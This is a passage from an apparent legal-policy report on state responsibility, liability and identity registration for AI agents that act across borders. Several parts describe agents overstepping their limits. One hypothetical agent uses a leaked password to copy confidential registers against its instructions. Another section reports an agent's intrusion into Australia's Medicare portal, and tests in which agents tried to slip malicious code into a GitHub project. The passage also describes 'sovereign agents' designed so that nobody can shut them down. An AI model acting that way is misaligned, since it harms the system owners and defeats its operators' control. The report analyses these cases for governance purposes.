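Most of the bargaining would be over the second paragraph. If any effect is sufficient, a small developer becomes answerable to nearly 200 legal systems for a misplaced web request. If the harm must be foreseeable, a developer can argue, often truthfully, that nobody foresaw what its agent did. Requiring "substantial harm" but not foreseeability is a workable compromise, provided that penalties stay low for those who took proper care. Governments also disagree in principle about applying national law abroad. *China's Position Paper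 on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that no country should impose rules on others unilaterally, although China's own 2021 personal data law covers foreign firms that serve people in China. Agreed limits on the effects doctrine might suit both China and the states whose companies it regulates.

Under the draft, C and D have duties to help but cannot claim jurisdiction based on the server or the platform alone. C and D would lose little, and developers would have two fewer legal systems to worry about. States that host large data centres might still object, since a claim over the server also gives them leverage in negotiations.

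The hard choice in the third paragraph concerns acts that A does not forbid. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to criminalize the same core acts, and a state that refuses to extradite its own national must submit the case to its own prosecutors. An agents treaty could adopt both rules for deliberate intrusion. For accidents, a duty to stop the agent and hand over its logs would be easier to accept than a duty to prosecute, and would probably help E more. The fourth paragraph could be weaker, requiring consultation but setting no order of priority. That would be easier to sign, but a company might then face several penalties for one act unless the text also requires each state to take account of the other states' penalties.

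Agents run by governments need separate treatment because one state's courts do not ordinarily judge another state's official acts. Drafters could list the acts that no state's agent may commit, such as altering another state's public registers, and leave open whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule, a question they would probably fail to settle. In their statements, Britain and Canada disagree about sovereignty, but both accept that governments with different theories can still agree that a particular act is wrongful.

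## Who answers for harm done abroad

When a foreign AI agent damages a government's systems, that government can make three separate complaints. It can accuse another state of doing the damage, accuse that state of failing to prevent it, or demand payment from the company or person behind the agent. These complaints follow different rules and are not all against the same defendant, and a government that loses on one may still win on another. Politicians tend to treat them as one complaint after an incident.

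### When an agent's act counts as a state's act

The International Law Commission is a body of 34 lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to set down and develop international law. In 2001 it finished the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

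Suppose country A's tax authority wants to find undeclared companies that its residents own abroad. It instructs an agent to search only the public pages of foreign company registers. Country E's register blocks the agent's requests. The agent then finds a password in a leaked file, logs in and copies confidential records.

If the tax authority ran the agent itself, the intrusion is A's act. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and the International Law Commission's commentary extends this to provincial and local bodies. Two papers from October 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, apply the article to software that acts alone. Both argue that when a state organ deploys an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried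 out the individual step. They discuss military cyber units, but the same reasoning applies to a tax office.

A would probably reply that the agent disobeyed. Article 7 denies that excuse to a state whose officials exceed their authority or ignore instructions while acting in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who shot a French national after failing to extort money from him, although they had acted outside their powers. The article does not fit an AI agent perfectly, because it refers to an organ, person or entity, and an agent is a tool that the organ uses. But its rationale fits very well. Spain argued in 1898 that without such a rule there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. Without it, a government could disown its software even more easily, because it holds the instructions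 and could produce an innocuous set.

A could also plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state accepted the risk. A government that gives an agent open access to the internet has probably done at least one of these.

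In tests run by the British AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub. The institute belongs to a government department, so its use of the agents is British conduct under Article 4, although no official wanted the deception. But Britain is responsible only if it also broke an obligation to the United States, and it is hard to name one. Nobody coerced the American government, the maintainer rejected the code, and Britain denies that sovereignty alone forbids such conduct. When governments run agents themselves, attribution may often be easier to establish than a breach.

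The analysis changes if A's tax authority hired a data firm to do the search. Article 5 covers a company that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct while its ticket sales do not. If A's tax law lets the firm demand records and assess debts, Article 5 may apply, and with it the rule on disobedience. If the firm only sells searches, E has to rely on Article 8, which attributes private conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it.

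Article 8 is hard to satisfy. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, organised and equipped the contra rebels and helped select their targets. The judges still would not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual guilt and the laws of war, not state responsibility.

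Under the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally assume the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. A told the firm to use only public pages, so A would probably not be responsible for the stolen password. A might still be responsible if its officials had watched the search as it ran and could have redirected the agent at any point, because a state with effective control remains responsible even when the contractor ignores a particular instruction.

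When a company's agent commits an intrusion for a ministry, the government's responsibility may depend on whether it wrote a contract first, even if the agent's conduct is the same, and this creates a poor incentive. A treaty could remove that incentive by treating any agent that a company runs on a government's behalf as the government's own.

Finally, suppose a credit-rating company in A ran the agent for its own business, and the agent broke the company's instructions. A neither authorised nor controlled the search, so attribution depends on what A does next. Article 11 covers conduct that a state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it. The International Court held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. A would be in a similar position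 if its intelligence service discovered the credit company's login and kept it open to read E's records. A minister's praise for the company's ingenuity would not make the search attributable to A, because verbal approval is not enough.

### When a state should have prevented the harm

Private companies run most agents, so an affected state will more often complain about what another government failed to do than about what it did. Such a complaint would rely on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from harming other states. Lawyers usually trace this duty to the Trail Smelter arbitration, about smoke that drifted from Canada into the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, about explosive mines in Albanian waters.

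From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted a few miles south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the start of 1932, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage from then until 1937. In 1941 it held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to measure them.

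In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court could not establish who had laid the mines. It found Albania responsible anyway, because Albania watched the strait closely, must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The judges held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. They would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters, but they let Britain prove it with circumstantial evidence, since a victim cannot easily investigate on another state's territory.

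The two cases suggest different claims about agents. The smelter had been running for years and everybody knew where the smoke came from, which resembles a company whose agents keep overloading foreign websites while its government does nothing. The Corfu judgment rests on a state's knowledge and its failure to act on it. A government that learned on Monday that a local firm's agent was inside a foreign hospital's network, and did nothing until Friday, would have serious difficulty denying responsibility.

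The International Law Commission generalised the idea in a second set of articles, the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under these, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The state must make an effort but does not have to guarantee the result. It does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee, but it must keep looking for activities that carry a risk. Whether an activity carries a risk depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, not on what the operator thought.

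A state also cannot use its own weak laws as an excuse. The commentary cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over a warship that a British yard had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that Britain also had a duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By that reasoning, a government would not be excused because it lacked the legal power to inspect an AI developer.

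The prevention articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", a limit that matters a great deal for software. The Commission added the phrase mainly to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, and required that the harm result from a physical quality of the activity itself. Storing explosives qualifies because they can blow up by accident, but running an agent that copies E's company records probably does not. An agent that opened a dam's gates would do physical damage, but a court would still have to decide whether running software is a physical activity in the required sense.

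States also disagree about whether the general duty applies online. Britain said in its 2021 statement on cyberspace that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule of due diligence there. France and the Netherlands, among others, hold that the duty applies.

In *AI Agents & Global Governance*, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, makes the main case for relying on existing law. It argues that governments already have obligations to respect sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights, and that these apply to agents as they do to any other technology. Its staff went further in their article for Just Security, writing that due diligence "arguably" requires states to guard against harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments, whether an agent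 malfunctions or somebody misuses it. An injured state could go to an international court, take countermeasures or turn to the Security Council.

International law leaves gaps in who answers for harm that AI agents cause abroad. State responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, but an agent's actions may be unpredictable. No central body enforces the rules, geopolitical divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council, and companies' human rights commitments are voluntary.

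The foreseeability gap has narrowed since they wrote. Before 2026, a government could plausibly say that nobody expected an agent looking up statistics to break into the site that held them. After that year's incidents, a properly informed observer knows about the risk. Nobody may be able to predict which website will be next, but the law has never required a state to foresee the particular accident.

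Enforcement has not improved in the same way. The International Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the winning state may wait a long time to be paid. In the Corfu case, the court awarded Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but Albania did not settle until 1992, for $2 million.

Due diligence also leaves some victims without a claim against the state, even when it works as intended. If the state of origin took every reasonable step and an agent did harm anyway, the state has done no wrong. Robert Rosenstock, an American member of the Commission, noted in a passage that the United Nations reproduces that a law of responsibility built on wrongful conduct does not cover harm from lawful acts done with due care. The victim then has to look to private law.

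### Suing the company or the user

In the land register case, an agent from a company in country A changed an entry in country E, and the true owner lost a sale. The owner has to find a court that will hear the claim, and that court has to decide which country's law applies.

If A and E are both in the European Union, the owner has a choice of courts. A claimant can always sue a company where it is based and, for harm outside a contract, can also sue where the harmful event occurred. In 1976 the EU's top court ruled on a case in which salt from French potash mines had polluted the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery's plants. It held that the claimant can choose either the place of the cause or the place of the damage, so the owner can sue at home.

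A separate EU regulation, Rome II, determines which country's law applies. This is normally the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a judge in A would apply E's law to the altered register. There are exceptions if both sides live in the same country or if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. The rule is easy to apply to a register, which belongs to one country, but harder to apply if an agent deletes files from a cloud account, because the server, the victim and the lost income may be in three countries. For purely financial loss, EU judges have held that the location of the victim's bank account is not enough by itself to give a court jurisdiction.

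If the company is outside the Union, E's national rules mostly determine whether its courts can hear the case. Rome II still determines which law applies, but the owner may then have to enforce the judgment in A. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention obliges its members to recognise one another's civil judgments in listed situations. For claims outside contract, the relevant ground covers only death, physical injury and harm to tangible property, so a lost sale would not qualify. The act that directly caused the harm must also have occurred in the country that gave the judgment. The owner might do better to sue in A from the start, at greater expense and perhaps in a foreign language.

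Once a court has decided which country's law applies, it has to decide who pays. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the fullest guidance on this question for English law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with harm that nobody intended. It does not bind judges, but they will probably find it persuasive.

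The taskforce concluded that contract and negligence can handle most cases. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasoned that nobody can sue an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for the system's acts, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable first. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, cannot be passed on, and an institution with such a duty will probably be liable for harm by its AI even if it was not careless in adopting it.

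Negligence would be harder for the landowner to prove. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and foreseeably caused the loss. Where several parties had each broken a duty, the taskforce thought that English judges could make causation easier to prove by asking whether each one materially contributed to the damage. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce nevertheless expects possible "liability gaps" when claimants have to prove how an autonomous system caused their loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in its discussion of registered agents, notes that the taskforce's statement leaves open the question of liability for agents that work alone through tasks with many steps, and the question of attribution when several AI systems in a supply chain each contribute to the damage. These circumstances almost exactly match the land register case, with its developer,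 rented server and third-party connector.

The taskforce indicated that the less a system depends on human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. A user who only asked for a list of owners would then have a better defence than one who approved each change. Under a California statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still contest causation and foreseeability, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

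Some legislators have gone beyond negligence. As Solicitors Journal explains, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect and damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When the manufacturer is outside the Union, a claimant can usually pursue an importer or representative inside it. But the directive protects only individuals, and it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, so a foreign ministry or a landowner who lost a sale could not use it. Singapore's government also considered strict liability in a May 2026 discussion paper, but did not adopt it. Critics worry that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike.

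### Strict liability for falling satellites

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable, meaning without proof of fault, for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Launching states include any state that launches the object or procures the launch, and any state whose territory or facility is used. If there are several, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Private launches count too, so the distinctions between Articles 4, 5 and 8 don't matter here. Governments present the claims to each other, and victims don't have to go through the launching state's courts first.

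On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada's northern territories and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams searched for the debris in two phases until October. Canada tested the convention by presenting its claim on 23 January 1979.

| Phase of the search in 1978 | Canada's total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
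|---|---|---|
| January to April | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| April to October | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada claimed less than half of the cost because it asked only for the extra spending the crash had caused, not what it would have spent anyway on its regular personnel and equipment. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about 50 per cent of the claim and 21 per cent of the total cost, without admitting liability.

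Because liability was strict, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor carelessly, which it could hardly have done without their files. It still had to show damage, which the convention defines as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. Nobody was hurt. Canada argued that the debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use, but the settlement left that point undecided. Either state could have requested a claims commission under the convention, but this would not have guaranteed payment, since the commission's decisions are binding only if both states agree that they will be.

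Some of the reasons states accepted this arrangement also apply to AI agents. A person under a satellite's path has no dealings with the launching state and cannot take precautions, and a landowner is in much the same position when a stranger's agent alters the land register. In both cases, the operator holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. The most capable models also come from companies in a few countries, just as rockets came from a few countries in 1972.

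The differences are larger, in my reading of the two fields' basic facts, and they affect cost above all.

Rocket launches are visible events that governments license in advance, and there are only a few hundred a year. A developer may run millions of agents in a day, and no official approves each one. Debris does physical damage that an inspector can photograph, whereas an agent may copy a file or make a wrong entry that nobody notices for months. The victim's own conduct also matters more with agents, because a ministry can reduce its risk by putting a password on a database, while a landowner can't protect a field from a falling satellite. A person can also download a model and run it abroad without the original developer's knowledge, so a rule that always held the developer's state liable would make it pay for agents it had no means of stopping.

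The convention's second rule covers damage by one state's satellite to another's in orbit. Because both states chose to operate there, the launching state is liable only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. A treaty on agents could similarly require payment for serious damage to bystanders, such as the landowner, even when nobody was at fault, and apply ordinary fault rules to losses between companies whose agents trade on the same platform.

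Compensation without fault can also come from parties other than states. The International Law Commission's 2006 draft principles on compensating victims of hazardous activities place liability primarily on the operator, without proof of fault, and encourage insurance and industry funds to back it up. The Commission described the scheme as general and residual and gave it the same scope as the prevention articles, so it too is limited to physical consequences. Drafters would have to drop that limit for agents. Apart from that limit, the model suits agents better than the space convention does, because the operator, unlike taxpayers in the state of origin, can price the risk and change the agent.

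### The Medicare portal under each set of rules

Australia would almost certainly fail if it accused the United States of entering the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI is a private company, and no American law gave it public authority for this research. The published record shows no sign that American officials instructed or controlled it, and the United States has not adopted the intrusion as its own.

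A claim that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion is only a little stronger. Nothing published suggests that American officials knew about the agent in June, and OpenAI itself documented the incident only in August. The harm, as far as Australia has described it, was neither physical nor clearly significant. Australia could point to the *Alabama* award and argue that the United States should have had laws requiring developers to contain their agents, but it would have to show that the risk was foreseeable at the time. Foreseeability would be much easier to show if another American company's agent did the same thing in 2027.

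OpenAI is the natural defendant, and since it was the model's developer, operator and user, a court would not have to divide blame among those roles. Services Australia could sue in California, where the company is based, or in Australia, where the intrusion took effect. Australian judges generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which would probably be Australia's. In California, the company could not use the model's autonomy as a defence. The agency would have difficulty recovering its loss, which seems to be mostly time and money spent on investigation, because common law courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by negligence. OpenAI could also argue that the portal's poor security contributed to the loss.

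Under a treaty modelled on the space convention, the United States would owe compensation without proof of fault if the treaty counted investigation costs as damage. If Australia calculated its claim as Canada did, it could include the fees of outside forensic experts, but not the ordinary salaries of staff who check the agency's inbox.

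## Identifying an agent and tracing its operator

Australia knew whom to blame for the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI wrote to tell it. Few victims can count on being told, and in some of the cases Transluce has published, nobody knows who ran the agent. A claim against a state or a company needs a defendant, so a treaty would have to give affected states a way to trace a server log entry to a person.

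### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) introduces the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI model's offer to speed up the home internet. The model starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. One agent appears in the logs as having approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

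The story contains most of the difficulties the three authors list. Agents work in swarms, and models from different companies can share one task. Many agents exist for only minutes. An operator can copy all or part of an agent, which leaves two candidates for the original. The operator can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the first version remains. Investigators cannot read an agent's goals from its internal code, so they have to guess from behaviour whether two agents were working together.

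Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to the human or company behind it. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They consider thick identity essential because even a careful operator cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" with identifiable human owners and AI managers. It could hold property and pay damages, and an act would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. They expect the AI managers to guard that certificate carefully, and they expect corporations that share it with the wrong agents to go bankrupt.

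That last expectation is untested, but a treaty does not depend on it. States' complaints are against other states, companies and people, so thin identity would be enough to start with.

Even thin identity resolves fewer legal questions than it seems to. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls the problem the "legal attribution gap" and lists six questions that the law must be able to answer for every act of an agent. In the land register case, the questions would be roughly these. For whom was the agent acting when it changed the owner's name? Did that person have authority to make the change, and did the authority pass properly from one agent to the next? Did the person have legal capacity, which a child, for example, may lack? What rights and obligations did the change create? Can anybody enforce them, and how? Who is liable for the loss, and for how much?

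An identifier can answer the first question and help with the second. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls for all six answers as fast as the agent acts, with evidence that a court could use. This is sensible for identity and authority, since a land registry has to decide within a second whether to accept a change. A judge can decide liability later, as happens after a car crash.

### China's identity layer, step by step

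*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed public descriptions of a national scheme, in this case China's. It was published in July, before a public launch planned for the third quarter of that year. The first author heads a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the platform, and the others work for institutions involved in it. The paper has no operating data, but its account of the scheme's weaknesses is unusually frank.

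Suppose a trader in Ningbo runs a purchasing agent on her own computer. She first has to prove who she is, but only once. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, sends her to the Ministry of Public Security's online identity service. The ministry checks her face, then sends SIC a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person. SIC never receives her name. The reference number stays the same whenever she deals with SIC but differs for every other service, so other services cannot use it to link her records.

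She then installs SIC's connector and links the agent to her registration. The agent has a private cryptographic key, which never leaves it, and a public key that others can use to check what the private key has signed. SIC records the public key against her reference number and issues a digital credential showing that the agent is linked to a verified person, without naming her. CNNIC, the national internet registry, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. The credential ties the key to a person and doesn't specify a model, so she could presumably keep the credential if she changed models.

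When the agent places an order with a supplier that requires accountability, it creates a fresh proof from the credential. The supplier's site checks the proof and keeps it as a record of which agent made the request. If SIC revokes the credential, the agent fails the next check. Sites may accept agents without a proof, but then the scheme leaves no record.

If the agent defrauds the supplier, the supplier cannot find out who runs it and has to go to the authorities. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is, and only that authority sees both answers.

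| Body | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's website | The agent's identifier and what it did there | Who runs the agent |
| SIC | The agent's key and address, and the reference number | The trader's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The name behind the reference number | Which agents she runs |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | The reference number and the name |
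| Legal authority, after both orders | The agent and the name | |

This split protects the trader against companies and thieves. Websites have no names to sell, and somebody who steals one agency's database gets only half of the link, which is useless without the other half. The split gives much less protection against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that both agencies belong to the same government and that no technical control blocks an improper order. Nobody tells the trader when she has been identified. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to look for abuse. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several key-holders to cooperate before a name is revealed would resist abuse better.

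The tracing also has gaps. Agents that the trader's agent starts can share its key, so the record leads to the group but not to the agent that acted. This hardly matters for thin identity, because the whole group traces back to the trader. Straw operators are a bigger problem, because a person who has passed the face check once can link any number of agents. A fraudster could pay a student to register a whole fleet, and the authorities would trace the agents to the student instead of the fraudster.

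### What standards bodies had adopted by late 2026

Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China's market regulator also released seven national standards in June on how agents connect, including one on identity codes. The standards are guidance, according to a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A foreign investigator might need to know both who built an agent, which that platform would reveal, and who runs it, which the identity layer conceals.

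The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST, the federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 whose agenda includes identity. In late October, Booth was still setting out design principles on the agency's blog, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations that train or test agents to collect and retain evidence of incidents, but compliance is voluntary.

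The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a public database. Each entry describes a product and does not identify individual running copies, which may number in the thousands. The EU's digital identity wallets will let people and businesses prove facts about themselves across borders, but He and colleagues note that the wallets have no provision for linking an agent to its owner.

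*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) surveyed the technical standards as they stood in mid-August. The World Wide Web Consortium has finished general formats for digital credentials, and China's scheme uses them. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, a proposal on authenticating agents was still an individual draft that no working group had taken up. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools, tightened its permission rules in July. Those rules govern what an agent may do on a server but do not settle who is legally responsible for it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that companies selling agent platforms issue identifiers in their own formats. A website may therefore be unable to read another vendor's credential.

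### Where recognition might stop

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's registrations, certificates or tests as its own. He and colleagues say that no such agreement exists for agent identities, and they predict that the agent economy will split along the line where legal safeguards differ. For example, if courts in country X closely supervise requests to identify people and courts in country Y do not, X should refuse to unmask an operator for Y unless the request meets X's own standards. They invite readers to test the prediction against the agreements that states make.

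They are probably right about names. A country that shelters exiled journalists will not tell their former government who runs a news-gathering agent. But recognition need not stop entirely at that line. A shop in X can accept a credential from Y as evidence that somebody has registered the agent. An affected state also often doesn't need the operator's name. In the land register case, country E wants the agent stopped, its logs preserved and the owner compensated. Country A could arrange all of this without identifying the property dealer if it took over the case itself. A government that withheld the name and did nothing would be sheltering the operator.

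### Flags, genuine links and flags of convenience

Shipping already depends on states accepting one another's registrations. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that maritime law has long treated the vessel itself as answerable when its owners are distant or unknown. The paper also cites a suggestion that AI governance copy the automatic identification system, which uses transponder signals to identify ships to nearby vessels and coastal authorities.

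A ship's register matters more than its transponder. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under one flag, and the flag state must keep a register, inspect the ship, ensure that its officers are qualified and hold inquiries into serious accidents. If another state finds clear signs that the flag state is neglecting these duties, it can report them, and the flag state must investigate. If a ship switches between two flags to suit its owner, other states may treat it as having none, and their warships may board it.

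The convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but does not define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* case that the purpose of the link is to make flag states carry out their duties. Other states cannot deny a ship's nationality because they think the link is weak. A 1986 UN convention tried to specify the link through ownership, crew and management, but too few states joined for it to enter into force.

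Shipowners therefore have a wide choice of flags, and many use a flag of convenience, from a country they have little connection with, to save on tax, wages or regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant shipping capacity, and private companies based in Virginia run two of those three registers. Operators of agents would be more tempted to do the same, because they could change registers in seconds. Chaffer and colleagues warn of "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its abilities and money but drops its record of sanctions by starting again under a new credential.

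Shipping found two partial remedies. First, European port authorities have jointly inspected foreign ships since 1982, detaining unsafe ones and publishing how each flag performs. Some flags of convenience, such as Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have tended to rank well. For agents, the equivalent of ports would be the platforms, cloud hosts and public registers that can turn them away. Second, the International Maritime Organization gives ships numbers that stay with the hull through every change of name, owner and flag. An agent has no hull, so the nearest equivalent would be a permanent number for its operator. A company is harder to replace than a piece of software, though probably not much harder, given how easily shell companies can be set up.

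### Privacy, surveillance and agents that never register

If every agent had to name its operator, a patient using an agent to compare clinics would reveal an illness to all of them. Arbel and colleagues propose a system like card payments, where the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank knows who the customer is. China's design applies the same idea, with government agencies in place of the bank.

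Opponents of surveillance will worry more about the agencies than the shops. In their paper, He and colleagues raise the objection that their scheme, taken as a whole, is a biometric register of who runs which software, with a switch that can cut off all of a person's agents at once and no settled right of appeal. They reply that linking an agent is voluntary under present Chinese law and that neither agency can identify anyone on its own. They conclude that the design is defensible only where somebody credibly constrains the tracing authority, and they decline to say whether anybody does so in China. It would therefore be a mistake for a treaty to require every member to copy the scheme. A treaty could instead require a court order for each unmasking, notice to the operator after the investigation ends, and published yearly totals.

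Open-weight models raise a different objection, because anyone can download and run one and remove any identifier the developer built in. This would defeat a scheme that labelled models. It matters less when the identifier is tied to the operator's key, because the operator of a downloaded model can register like anybody else. The remaining problem is operators who do not want to register.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that market pressure would get those operators to join. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand. Dishonest agents can present false credentials, some of their customers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, much as banks must check their customers. The requirement would perhaps start with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.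 They say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks.

That assurance is hard to believe for the open web. An agent can operate an ordinary browser, so a website that wanted to exclude unregistered agents would have to ask human visitors to prove they are human. The Medicare statistics portal was meant for anyone to read. Credentials can protect bank transfers or changes to a land register much better than they can protect a public page.

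Some agents may be impossible to bring under any register. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that hold their own keys, pay for their own computing and run in sealed hardware on networks of volunteers' machines, so that no single party, including whoever launched them, can shut them down. Arbel and colleagues would answer that every agent needs computing power and that sellers will prefer customers they can sue. This may hold for large cloud companies, but the argument is much weaker for networks built to serve anyone who pays. Tankers that carry sanctioned oil already turn off their transponders and falsely claim national flags. A register does not stop these ships, but it gives port officials a reason to detain them. Similarly, a missing credential could give a land registry a reason to refuse an agent's request to change a record.

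### What a treaty would have to standardise

States would need to agree on what a national register records for each agent: a unique identifier, a public key, the operator responsible, a contact available at any hour, and whether the registration is still valid. They would not need a single world register or a common technology. The operator should have to register where the people who control the agent work, because a vaguer requirement may achieve little, as it has in shipping, where the law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define it. Registers would also have to share the permanent numbers of operators whose registrations they have withdrawn, so that a banned operator could not register in another country.

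An agent that starts or hires another agent would have to pass along its identifier, so that the last log in the chain still leads to the first operator. That operator would record which user set the task. In the land register case, E's log would lead to the company in A, and the company's records would lead to the dealer in B.

Both the operator and the service that the agent contacts would need to log the time, the identifier, the request and the result. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion, so an agency that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of it left to check. A year would be a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of actions that change data or move money. Sites could delete records of ordinary page visits much sooner, which would also ease the privacy problem.

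Finally, the treaty would have to say which authority may send a tracing request, what evidence the request must include and how quickly the state of registration must reply. That state could then either name the operator or take action itself, by stopping the agent, preserving the logs and reporting what it had done. If a state repeatedly did neither, the other members could stop accepting its registrations. The *Saiga* judgment does not allow this sanction against a ship whose link to its flag state is weak.

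## Contracts, trade and access to platforms

Most agents that work across borders will buy, sell or negotiate, and nobody will need to trace them. The usual legal question will be whether their deals bind the companies that sent them. States partly answered this question two decades ago, because companies' computers were already sending each other orders.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial rules for states to adopt. Its 2005 Electronic Communications Convention covers contracts between businesses in different countries but not consumer purchases. Under Article 12, a contract that an automated system makes with a person or another system is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. Under Article 14, a person who makes a typing error while dealing with a company's system can withdraw the mistaken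 part if the system gave no chance to correct it, they notify the company promptly, and they have not benefited from the goods.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting followed in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. It covers systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same, including AI agents. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that the software has its own will. Article 5 repeats the convention's rule on validity and extends it to single steps, such as an offer or the rejection of an insurance claim.

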